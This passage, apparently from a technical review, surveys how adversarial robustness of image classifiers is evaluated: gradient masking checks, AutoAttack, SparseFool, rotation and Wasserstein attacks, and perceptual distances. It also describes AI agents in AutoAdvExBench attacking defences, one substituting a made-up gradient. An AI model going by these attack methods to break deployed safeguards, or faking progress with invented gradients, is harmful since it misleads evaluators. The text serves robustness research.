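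Another test is to replace the gradient in the attack with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The defence performed about as well against the noise attack as against the attack using its real gradient, so the paper attributes its apparent robustness to masking. The perturbation budget has to be large enough for a working attack to succeed, because a truly robust network would resist both attacks at a small budget.

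### Comparing attacks at the same budget

The next signs come from running several fixed-budget attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks this way. PGD (projected gradient descent) takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back inside the budget after each one. SPSA estimates a direction from the loss at random nearby points, without backpropagation. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for five of the networks, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 unless noted.

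| Network | No attack | Fast gradient sign | PGD | PGD at 16/255 | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on fast-gradient examples | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trained with gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 41.0 | 0 |
| Trained on PGD examples | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

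An iterative attack can repeat a single-step attack's move and then improve on it, so if the single step succeeds more often, masking or a badly chosen step size is hampering the iterative attack. But this check often misses masking. The fast gradient sign method didn't beat PGD on any of the 25 networks, including the six that Gomes identifies as masked.

The opposite pattern was more common. On the network trained on fast-gradient examples, accuracy was higher under the fast gradient sign method than with no attack, while PGD reduced it to zero. Gomes treats a gap like this as a further sign of masking. The gap also appears on the undefended network, but it does no harm there because nobody claims that network is robust.

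Full access to a model should help an attacker, so a gradient-free attack shouldn't do better than a gradient-based one. If it does, the gradients or the settings of the gradient-based attack are suspect. A gradient-free attack that finds little doesn't rule out these problems, because it may just be weak. On Feature Scatter, the gradient-free attack SPSA beat the gradient-based PGD by only half a percentage point, but AutoAttack lowered accuracy by another 28 points. On the network with clipped gradients, SPSA did much worse than PGD, but AutoAttack changed the class of every image.

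Robust accuracy should also fall steadily as the budget grows. Doubling the budget lowered PGD accuracy by 21.5 points on the network trained on PGD examples but by only 6 points on Feature Scatter. The smaller drop was a clear warning sign of gradient masking, which the comparison with SPSA had barely shown.

One test for gradient masking is to remove the limit on the perturbation. Accuracy should then fall to zero, because an attacker could turn every image into the same grey square. PGD reached zero on Feature Scatter, so this test missed the masking there. DeepFool already searches without a limit, so a run that fails to change the classifier's decision is a reason to suspect masking.

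### What AutoAttack adds

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks with fixed settings into AutoAttack. An image counts as broken if any of the four changes its predicted class within the perturbation budget.

Two of the attacks are versions of APGD. APGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far. One version uses cross-entropy, which saturates when the network is very confident. The other uses the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

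$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct class's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The numerator is the correct class's smallest margin over any other class. Dividing by a difference between logits cancels any constant that multiplies all of them, so scaling up the logits can't mask this loss's gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant and aims it at nine wrong classes in turn. The basic formula needs at least three classes, which is presumably why *Busting the Paper Ballot* used a modified version to overcome zero gradients.

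The third attack, FAB, linearises the differences between logits as DeepFool does, so misleading gradients can make it fail in the same way. Croce and Hein pair it with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Square Attack makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, using up to 5,000 queries. The table shows robust accuracy in percent for four networks.

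| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, network 1 | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| CIFAR-10, network 2 | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |
| MNIST, with a proved bound | 98.38 | 95.32 | 94.88 | 96.84 | 93.97 | 93.96 | 96.38 |

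The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes its loss jump as the input changes. FAB didn't change the network's decision on any image it had classified correctly, so FAB alone would have made the network look perfectly robust at this budget. Square Attack cut its accuracy to 20.44%. DeepFool depends on the same linearisation as FAB, so there's no reason to expect it to do better. But Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on network 2, so it can't replace the gradient-based attacks.

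All but one of 49 deterministic networks had lower robust accuracy under AutoAttack than their developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for defended networks, runs AutoAttack on its entries. According to Pintor and colleagues, it flags an evaluation as possibly flawed when accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the other three attacks. The MNIST network in the table would get this flag because the gradient-based attacks were slightly weak on it. But its developers had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images are robust at this budget, so AutoAttack's 93.96% is at most 0.64 points too high.

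To test CLEVER scores with AutoAttack, the evaluator sets each image's budget just below its own score, so that any success disproves that score.

### Attacks that fit the defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack, which uses the same settings for every network, as a minimal test for new defences. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues argue that standard attacks with default settings aren't enough, because researchers developed them against older defences. They ask evaluators to work out why an attack fails and then design one that avoids the obstacle. This advice is hard to follow. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined 13 defences that had appeared after these guidelines and found that the evaluations of all 13 had overestimated robustness.

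One defence originally evaluated with DeepFool compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its developers couldn't backpropagate through the compression, so they ran DeepFool on the undefended network and tested the resulting images on the defended one. Pintor and colleagues repeated this evaluation on 100 images, using a model with an extra layer that distorts its outputs, and measured 74% robust accuracy. They then used BPDA to approximate gradients through the compression and the extra layer. They also replaced DeepFool with PGD, which pushes the network towards a confident error, and robust accuracy fell to 1% with both changes.

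Masking may not explain the whole fall, since the new evaluation changed the attack as well as the gradients. DeepFool stops just past the undefended network's boundary, where a slight change from compression can undo the perturbation. The distance it measures therefore applies to the undefended network and can't be used for the defended system. No published robustness claim that relied on CLEVER seems to have been re-evaluated in a similar way.

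Transfer attacks reuse perturbations from another model, as Papernot and colleagues did with their substitute network. When such an attack succeeds, a line search on the target can shorten the perturbation. A failed attack is much weaker evidence about the target's robustness. In the JPEG case, APGD perturbations from the undefended network left accuracy at 51% with one loss and 70% with the other, even though an adapted attack could reduce it to 1%.

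*Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, argues against gradient masking partly because perturbations transferred from another model did worse than direct attacks. This is what one would expect without masking, but it could also mean that the other model was too different from the detector. The paper leaves query-based attacks and the full AutoAttack to future work.

An attack on a randomised defence needs to average gradients over random draws. AutoAttack computes 20 gradients at each point and follows their mean, and it normally omits FAB on randomised networks. FAB and DeepFool both produce points so close to the decision boundary that a new random draw can make the network classify them correctly again. On one randomised CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 63% under FAB and about 10% under the full set of attacks.

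Averaging also helps when a deterministic network has a jagged loss. For a k-winners-take-all network, Pintor and colleagues averaged over 2,000 noisy copies of the input, ran more iterations and kept the best point from each run. Together, these changes reduced the measured robust accuracy from 67% to 9%.

Decision-based attacks need only the predicted class, so masked gradients and saturated probabilities don't affect them. They typically start from an image of another class and move towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The simplest version is a binary search along a straight line. For example, when the test classifier's inputs are rounded up to multiples of 0.25, every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER returns its cap of 0.5. A search between (1, 0.5) and (1, 2), which belongs to the other class, finds a change of class at a distance of 0.25 from (1, 0.5), so CLEVER's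 score is too high by a factor of two. On images, a single straight line rarely gives such a short perturbation, and decision-based attacks may need many thousands of queries, so a long distance from one of them is weak evidence of robustness.

### Scoring the masking itself

Pintor and colleagues turned common attack failures into six automatic checks, each with a remedy.

| Problem | When the check raises a flag | Remedy |
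|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The gradient is zero or returns an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by at least 10% on average within an L2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradients |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Keep the best point |
| Unfinished search | The last ten iterations still produced at least 1% of the total improvement | More iterations or larger steps |
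| Failed transfer | The perturbation fools the stand-in model but not the real one | A closer stand-in |
| Failure without a budget | The attack fails even with unlimited perturbations | A different loss |

Pintor and colleagues tested the checks on seven defences whose original evaluations they already knew to be wrong, and at least one check flagged each evaluation. Fixing the problems lowered robust accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation and from 48% to 0% for an ensemble whose developers had used only ten PGD steps. The checks flagged nothing in the sound evaluations of an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. These results show that the checks recognise known problems, but not how often they would catch a new one.

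The check for failure without a budget also flagged six newer defended networks, and Pintor and colleagues concluded that the evaluations of these networks were unreliable. That conclusion may be too harsh. One of the six came from a paper on training with extra unlabelled images, and APGD without a budget failed on three or four of the ten images tested. When Gomes ran PGD without a budget on a network from the same paper, it succeeded on every image, so the flag may have come from APGD's settings.

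Gomes wanted to measure the degree of masking with less computation than strong attacks require. The two most successful of his five metrics compare the directions of perturbations. One is the cosine between the perturbations from the fast gradient sign method and PGD, which is 1 when they point the same way. The other is the average cosine between PGD's perturbations at consecutive iterations. Low values mean that the first gradient was a poor indicator of which way to perturb the input.

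At a budget of 8/255, the first metric was 0.72 for the network trained on PGD examples, 0.48 for Feature Scatter and 0.07 for the network trained on fast-gradient examples. Lower scores went with more severe masking by Gomes's other measures. But the undefended ResNet-18 scored 0.06, so a low value is suspicious only when the network also appears robust. Gomes notes that each architecture needs its own baseline.

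These metrics also have a built-in advantage in his tests. He judged them partly by how well they correlated with the accuracy gap between the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and the first metric compares the same two attacks. Both metrics rely on PGD, so they can't reveal masking that defeats PGD completely.

The metric based on DeepFool did worst. It compares the margin's gradient at the original image with the gradient at the point where DeepFool stops. The badly masked network trained on fast-gradient examples scored 0.79, well above the 0.53 of one of the most robust networks in the study. Gomes suggests that the metric may depend too much on how well DeepFool works on each network. A good score on this metric is weak evidence that a DeepFool distance is reliable.

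### Automated testing and current practice

Adapting an attack to a defence still takes expert work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do it, using 51 implementations of defences from research code and 24 simplified versions from a self-study course. An AI agent receives the code and has to produce adversarial images within a set budget. It succeeds if the images cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal value.

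The agent works in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form, made 22 of those differentiable, produced a working single-step attack on 13, and produced a working iterative attack on 11. In one failure, the agent used the sum of the input pixels as a made-up gradient for a non-differentiable layer. When the gradients existed but pointed in a useless direction, it never found the right fix.

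In the conference version of the benchmark, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the simplified defences and 30% of the research ones, while the best combination of agents broke 87% and 37%. Current models may do considerably better, since these scores are from 2025 and *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public record of attacks, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For now, an agent's successful attack is as valid as anyone else's, because running the classifier confirms it, but a failed attempt is weak evidence that the defence works.

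*Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes work on gradient masking as "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agent-based systems. Its recent examples include defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it. Earlier evaluations computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion steps, and the tool DiffBreak now supplies correct ones.

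Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider even robustness to small L-p perturbations largely unsolved, but they see image classifiers as an easier case than language models. For image classifiers, the evaluator has to ensure that the input gradient is smooth and leads to adversarial examples. Language models take discrete text as input, so gradients are less useful, and people still find attacks that automated searches miss. A successful attack is also harder to define, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful. And because no prompt should produce a harmful answer, there's no natural limit on how far an attacker may change the input.

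### Why passing every test proves no lower bound

Each of these tests checks for a particular failure or kind of perturbation. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none.

A CLEVER score can also be wrong without any masking, as the one-ReLU classifier showed. An attack would expose that error, but in a real network both the samples and the attacks may miss the weak region.

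More random testing doesn't solve this. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but an attacker may be able to search for it directly.

Only a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried. Among the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the MNIST network with the proved bound of 93.32% is unusual in having such a proof. The CIFAR-10 network with the best result in their main comparison kept 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255. It has no proved bound, so its accuracy under the strongest possible attack within that budget could be anywhere from zero to 59.53%.

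## What an L-p distance leaves out

Even a proved lower bound covers only changes inside one L-p ball. A slightly rotated photograph looks much the same to a person but lies far outside any ball that a verifier could certify. The measured distance also depends on the norm, the units of the input and how the evaluator averages over images.

### Comparing distances across norms

The test classifier's minimum perturbation at (1, 0.5) is 0.366 in L1, 0.350 in L2 and 0.272 in L-infinity. This doesn't mean that the classifier is weakest against L-infinity changes. The L-infinity length of any change is at most its L2 length, which is at most its L1 length, so the three minima come in this order for every classifier. With $d$ input numbers, the L2 length is also at most $\sqrt d$ times the L-infinity length, which gives

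$$\Delta_\infty\le\Delta_2\le\sqrt d\,\Delta_\infty.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $\sqrt d$ is about 55, so even if we know the L2 minimum exactly, the L-infinity minimum is uncertain by a factor of about 55.

DeepFool and CLEVER both divide the margin by the gradient's dual norm, so whether a gradient counts as steep depends on the choice of norm. Suppose two linear classifiers each have 100 inputs and a margin of 1. Classifier A gives one input a weight of 10 and the rest a weight of 0, while classifier B gives every input a weight of 1.

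| Minimum perturbation in | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| L2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 0.01 |

B is ten times as robust as A in L1, equally robust in L2 and a tenth as robust in L-infinity. The ranking of trained networks can also change with the norm. On CIFAR-10, Weng and colleagues' attacks needed larger L2 perturbations to fool the network with one hidden layer than to fool the convolutional network, but smaller L-infinity perturbations.

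### Counting changed pixels

Some attackers can alter only a few pixels but can alter them as much as they like. The usual measure here is L0, the number of pixels that change. L0 isn't a norm, because doubling the size of a change doesn't double the number of pixels changed. It therefore has no dual norm, so DeepFool has no step formula for it. CLEVER also fails, since an L0 ball of radius 1 includes arbitrarily large changes to one pixel.

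A lower bound on the L1 distance gives some information about L0, the number of input values that change. If every value stays between 0 and 1, each one that changes adds at most 1 to the L1 distance. A proved L1 lower bound of 3.2 therefore means that at least four values have to change.

*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) adapts DeepFool to sparse changes. Minimising L0 is NP-hard, so it minimises L1 instead, which tends to concentrate a change on few pixels. Running DeepFool in L1 isn't enough, because it can produce pixel values outside the valid range. It fooled VGG-16, an ImageNet network, on almost every image by changing only 0.037% of the pixels, but many of the new values were invalid, and clipping them cut the success rate to 13%. Clipping during DeepFool's iterations didn't help.

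SparseFool handles the limits directly:

1. Run ordinary L2 DeepFool from the current point to find a point near the boundary.
2. Compute the margin's gradient there, and treat the boundary as a flat plane perpendicular to it.
3. Change the input number with the largest gradient component until the input reaches the plane or the number reaches its limit. In the second case, leave that number alone from then on and continue with the next largest.
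4. Stop if the class has changed, otherwise return to step 1 from the new point.

A setting called $\lambda$ moves the plane further past the boundary. Larger values need fewer rounds but change more pixels.

Suppose again that the test classifier's second input can't exceed 0.7. L1 DeepFool raises it from 0.5 to 0.7 and then stalls. SparseFool also raises it to 0.7, then changes the class by moving the first input from 1 to 1.8. Moving only the first input, to just above 1.732, would also have changed the class. The shortest L1 change has length 0.628 and alters both inputs, while the one-input change has length 0.732, so minimising L1 distance doesn't always minimise the number of inputs changed.

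The same problem appears on real networks. Modas and colleagues compared SparseFool with JSMA, Papernot's attack that changes a few pixels at a time, and the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search. They started the search at one pixel and allowed more until it succeeded. The table gives the median share of pixels changed, with the average time per image in brackets.

| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
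|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.66% (0.14 s) | 4.85% (0.66 s) | 9.43% (310 s) |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% (0.34 s) | 2.25% (6.28 s) | 0.15% (103 s) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.27% (0.69 s) | 3.91% (8.73 s) | 0.20% (167 s) |

On CIFAR-10, SparseFool changed about six to seven times as many pixels as the one-pixel attack, which was tested on only 100 images because it was so slow. SparseFool's count is an upper bound on the L0 minimum, but it can be loose. SparseFool is faster, however. On four ImageNet networks, it fooled them on every image, changing 0.21% of the pixels on average in about 7 seconds.

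These sparse changes can be easy to see, because each altered pixel may go from black to white. Modas and colleagues therefore limited how much each pixel value could change. On 100 ImageNet images, a limit of about 25 brightness levels out of 255 hardly increased the number of pixels SparseFool had to change.

Robustness to L-infinity perturbations carried over only partly to L0 perturbations. After L-infinity adversarial training, the median share of pixels that SparseFool changed on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 rose from 1.27% to 2.44%, or from about 13 pixels to 25. Modas and colleagues call this a slight change. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022), a thesis that revisits SparseFool, suggests that sparse and L-infinity perturbations exploit different image features.

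### Units, image size and averages

The size of the change that a distance of 1 represents depends on whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Preprocessing causes subtler errors. Many ImageNet pipelines divide each colour channel by roughly 0.225, so a length of 1 at the network's input is about 0.225 in pixel units. If the divisors differ more between channels, a ball in the network's units isn't a ball in pixel units.

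Image size also affects L1 and L2 lengths. Doubling an image's width and height by copying each pixel into a block of four doubles the L2 length of a visible change and quadruples its L1 length, but leaves its L-infinity length the same. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image in this way from 32 to 224 pixels a side multiplies L2 lengths by 7 and L1 lengths by 49. Dividing an L2 length by $\sqrt d$ gives the typical change per input number, which removes this effect.

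DeepFool's original measure divides the perturbation's L2 norm by the image's L2 norm, so it depends on the image's brightness. In the L-infinity version, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide by the largest pixel value in the image, which is 1 whenever any pixel is fully white. Their L2 and L-infinity results therefore differ in normalisation as well as norm.

An average over images can hide the inputs that an attacker would choose. Suppose network A has a minimum perturbation of 1 on 90 images and 0.01 on the other 10, while network B has 0.8 on all 100. A has the higher mean (0.901) and the higher median (1), but an attacker limited to perturbations of size 0.5 can fool A on 10 images and B on none.

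### Rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting an image changes nearly every pixel value, so even a small movement has a large L-p distance. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) reports two such examples on 32-by-32 images, a dog that a network called a cat and a horse that it called a truck. Both differed from their originals in at least 3,010 of 3,072 pixel values, with an L2 distance of at least 15.8. The best attacks on standard CIFAR-10 networks need a median L2 distance of about 0.1. A minimum-norm attack would never return the rotated image, because it can find changes more than a hundred times smaller.

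In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested how well networks withstand these movements, allowing rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They searched this range in three ways: 200 gradient steps on the angle and the shifts, the worst of ten random choices, and a grid of 775 combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

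| Network | No attack | Gradient steps | Worst of ten | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| MNIST, adversarially trained in L-infinity | 98.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained in L-infinity | 80.2 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

Adversarial training in L-infinity barely improved robustness to rotation on CIFAR-10 and made it much worse on MNIST, even though it is one of the most effective ways to increase L-infinity robustness. A large minimum perturbation in L-infinity is therefore poor evidence of robustness to rotation.

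A rotation can also push part of an object out of the frame, which could explain why a network fails. To rule this out, Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

Gradient steps did worse than ten random guesses on every network in the table. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. A version of DeepFool that followed gradients in the angle would probably get stuck too. With only three quantities to vary, though, a grid search is feasible, unlike one over thousands of pixels.

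One can therefore estimate a minimum rotation in degrees. In 2015, Fawzi and Frossard, who also worked on DeepFool, computed the smallest transformation that fools a network and used it to compare architectures. The angles that fool a network form separate clusters, and repeated halving could settle on a larger angle and miss a smaller one, so the search has to work outwards from zero in small steps. Even then it gives only an upper bound, because a smaller angle between two steps might also fool the network.

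### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance measures the work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, compare it with L-infinity on a six-pixel image. Shifting the picture by one pixel is a small change in Wasserstein distance but the largest possible change in L-infinity. Making every pixel slightly greyer is a small change in L-infinity but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because brightness has to move across half the image.

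For a linear margin, the minimum is again easy to derive. Moving an amount $a$ of brightness from pixel $i$ to pixel $j$, a distance $C_{ij}$ away, costs $aC_{ij}$ and lowers the margin by $a(w_i-w_j)$. If the pixels have enough brightness to give and room to receive it, the minimum distance is

$$\frac{m(x_0)}{\max_{i\ne j}\,(w_i-w_j)/C_{ij}}.$$

The denominator replaces the dual norm. It is large when the gradient differs sharply between neighbouring pixels, whereas an L-p dual norm ignores where the pixels are. If the margin is 2 and the largest difference between neighbours is 4, the minimum is 2/4 = 0.5, which means moving half a unit of brightness by one pixel.

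Wong and colleagues attacked networks with a version of PGD that pulls the image back into a Wasserstein ball after each step. At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving 10% of the image's brightness by one pixel, a standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell from 94.7% to 3%. The accuracy of a network trained to be certifiably robust to L-infinity changes fell only from 66% to 61%, so some of that robustness seemed to carry over to Wasserstein attacks.

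That attack turned out to be weak. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed the exact distances of the attack's projected images and found that they were always much smaller than the budget allowed. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) lowered the average radius needed to fool a standard MNIST network from 0.443 to 0.135, mainly by taking larger steps that used the gradient's values rather than only its signs. On a CIFAR-10 network that Wong and colleagues had trained to resist Wasserstein attacks, accuracy at one radius was 82% under the old attack and 20% under the new one. The apparent transfer from L-infinity training may also shrink under the stronger attack.

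Hu and colleagues also found a flaw in the distance itself. The original definition rescales both images to the same total brightness before comparing them, so a dimmed image is at a Wasserstein distance of zero from the original. Yet dividing every pixel value by 30 made Wong and colleagues' robust MNIST network misclassify 86% of the test images. The corrected definition requires total brightness to stay the same, which fixes the flaw but means dimming no longer counts as a perturbation.

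Attacks still give upper bounds on the smallest perturbation in Wasserstein distance, but useful lower bounds are harder to get. Wong and colleagues found that existing certification methods can't give useful guarantees over Wasserstein balls, and they expect provable robustness there to require new techniques.

### Attacks that nobody trained against

Rotations and Wasserstein changes are only two of the many kinds of perturbation that an L-p distance leaves out. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions fake eyeglasses, stickers and 3D-printed objects, which are difficult even to describe mathematically. It argues that any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient.

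Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with ImageNet-UA, a framework that tests a network against attacks not used in its training, including four new ones. They found that existing defences gave little protection against these attacks and that L-infinity evaluations gave a narrow picture of robustness. Such a test samples more kinds of change than an L-p ball contains, but it can't cover every kind.

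### Whether L-p length matches what people see

Researchers often justify small L-p balls by saying that a person wouldn't notice the change. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 participants, who each chose from ten labels for small images. One group saw the originals. Another saw adversarial examples designed to fool only a network. A third saw images at a similar distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

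| Dataset and size of change | Originals | Designed to fool a network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 4.5–4.9% of pixels (L0) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 distance 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity distance 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Images at similar L-p distances can therefore look very different to people. These results and the rotated dog and horse support Sharif and colleagues' conclusion that a small L-p distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

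The result depends on the size of the change, as they acknowledge. An L2 distance of 6 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a typical change of 0.11 in each pixel value. The best attacks find perturbations with a median L2 distance of about 0.1. This corresponds to a typical change of 0.002, less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image, which a person is unlikely to see. The mismatch matters more for robust networks, because their minimum perturbations are larger.

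Other studies also find that L-p norms measure perceived similarity poorly. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images and report that L-p norms don't correlate with the ratings. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), twenty people picked the images closest to an original. They largely agreed with one another but not with a ranking by L1 distance, which suggests that people share a judgement of similarity that a better measure could match.

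Finding that measure has proved difficult. SSIM, a common score of image similarity that reaches 1 for identical images, gave 0.36 for the horse and its slightly transformed copy, but 0.95 for two portraits of different people, one made by swapping faces. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures, including SSIM, the Wasserstein distance and distances between a network's internal features, with people's judgements of when a change becomes just noticeable. None matched. The L3 norm, which hardly anyone uses for adversarial examples, came closest, but even that left considerable variation.

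*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports a better result for LPIPS, which compares two images by the features that a neural network computes from them. With features from AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with human perception across seven types of attack at three strengths each. Both this result and the negative one for network features may hold, because a distance can track how visible different attacks are overall and still mispredict when a person will first notice a change to a particular image.

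An attack can search for a small LPIPS perturbation, and any success gives an upper bound on the LPIPS minimum. DeepFool's step even has an equivalent. For a small change $\delta$, the LPIPS distance is approximately $\|J\delta\|_2$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivatives of the features. With margin $m$ and margin gradient $g$, the distance to the linearised boundary is then

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{g^{\top}(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g}},$$

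provided that the inverse exists. The approximation only holds near the current image, so the attack has to recompute $J$ as it moves.

CLEVER's lower bound does not carry over directly to LPIPS, because its proof uses a norm that measures a change in the same way everywhere, while LPIPS gives the same pixel change different lengths on different images. The smallest LPIPS distance that changes the decision also depends on two networks, the classifier and the one inside LPIPS. If the network inside LPIPS is AlexNet, and its features barely respond to a perturbation that changes the classifier's decision, the minimum will be tiny even if a person can see the perturbation clearly.

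### When the true class changes

A minimum perturbation can also be too large. Some small perturbations change what an image shows, so the network should change its decision, but the definition counts every change of decision as a failure. In Sharif and colleagues' study, editing about 4.5% of the pixels by hand (roughly 35 of 784) made people read a different digit. Similarly, the enlarged DeepFool perturbation turned a "1" into something like a "7". A network that still classified that image as a "1" would be wrong, but its minimum perturbation would be larger as a result.

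Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe an attack that makes small changes to an input so that human labellers assign it a different class while the network keeps its original answer. The attack worked on networks with certified robustness, and some of the changes lay inside the certified region. In those cases the certificate correctly guaranteed that the network's answer would stay the same, but that answer was now wrong. They also found that defences against ordinary adversarial examples made networks more vulnerable to this attack.

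If two images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and a network classifies both correctly, its decision must change somewhere on the line between them, so their minimum perturbations can't add up to more than $D$. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that images from different categories can be very close in L-p distance, so a single target radius for a whole dataset may be too large for some images.

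### The dispute over the L-p model

Kang and colleagues think real attackers are unlikely to use only small L-p perturbations, and expect them to change methods as defences improve. An attacker wearing printed glasses to fool face recognition doesn't need the glasses to be invisible. Engstrom and colleagues add that carefully optimised pixel changes are unlikely to arise by accident, whereas cameras routinely produce rotated and off-centre images.

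Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concede that the L2 model "may not seem particularly realistic" for images, but defend it as a basic case that researchers can analyse. They see networks' continued vulnerability to L2 perturbations, after years of work, as a reason to return to fundamentals. L2 distances also have a simple geometric meaning, as the distance to the decision boundary, and can help explain what a network has learned. They also point to uses outside security.

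Much of this disagreement is about what the measurement is for. The geometric argument holds even if no attacker uses an L2 perturbation, because the distance to the boundary is a property of the network. The argument gives much less support to a claim that a deployed system is secure. That claim depends on whether gains in L-p robustness carry over to other changes, and the results for rotations and shifts are discouraging.

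## Choosing a measurement and reporting it

An engineer choosing between two classifiers needs a different number from a buyer who wants a guarantee, even for the same network. ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), an overview of robustness testing from two international standards bodies, therefore has evaluators set the goal before they plan the tests, by stating how robust the system has to be and which metrics would show it. For small perturbations, four goals cover most cases.

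| Decision | Measurement that fits | What DeepFool can add | What CLEVER can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of several models to use | Robust accuracy over a range of lengths | A quick way to reject a weak model | Very little |
| Where a network's decision boundary lies | Minimum-norm distance for each image | A point near the boundary, to refine with other attacks | An estimate of how steep the margin gets nearby |
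| Whether a defence withstands a stated attacker | Robust accuracy at that attacker's budget | Any success within the budget counts against the defence | Low scores suggest which images to attack first |
| Whether a decision is guaranteed | Proved lower bound | A length above which no proof can exist | A first guess at the radius to try |

CLEVER scores can't establish which of two models is more robust, because the ratio of the score to the true distance varies between networks. A score is safe to use as a verifier's first guess, since the proof doesn't depend on where the search starts.

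### Robust accuracy as a curve

AttackBench scores attacks by plotting robust accuracy, here written $\rho(\varepsilon)$, against the permitted perturbation length $\varepsilon$. The same curve also describes a model, and all the usual summaries can be computed from it. The median distance is the length at which the curve passes 50%, the mean distance is the area under the curve, and a fixed-budget test gives the curve's height at one point.

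These summaries can disagree. Suppose two models have these minimum perturbations on five images:

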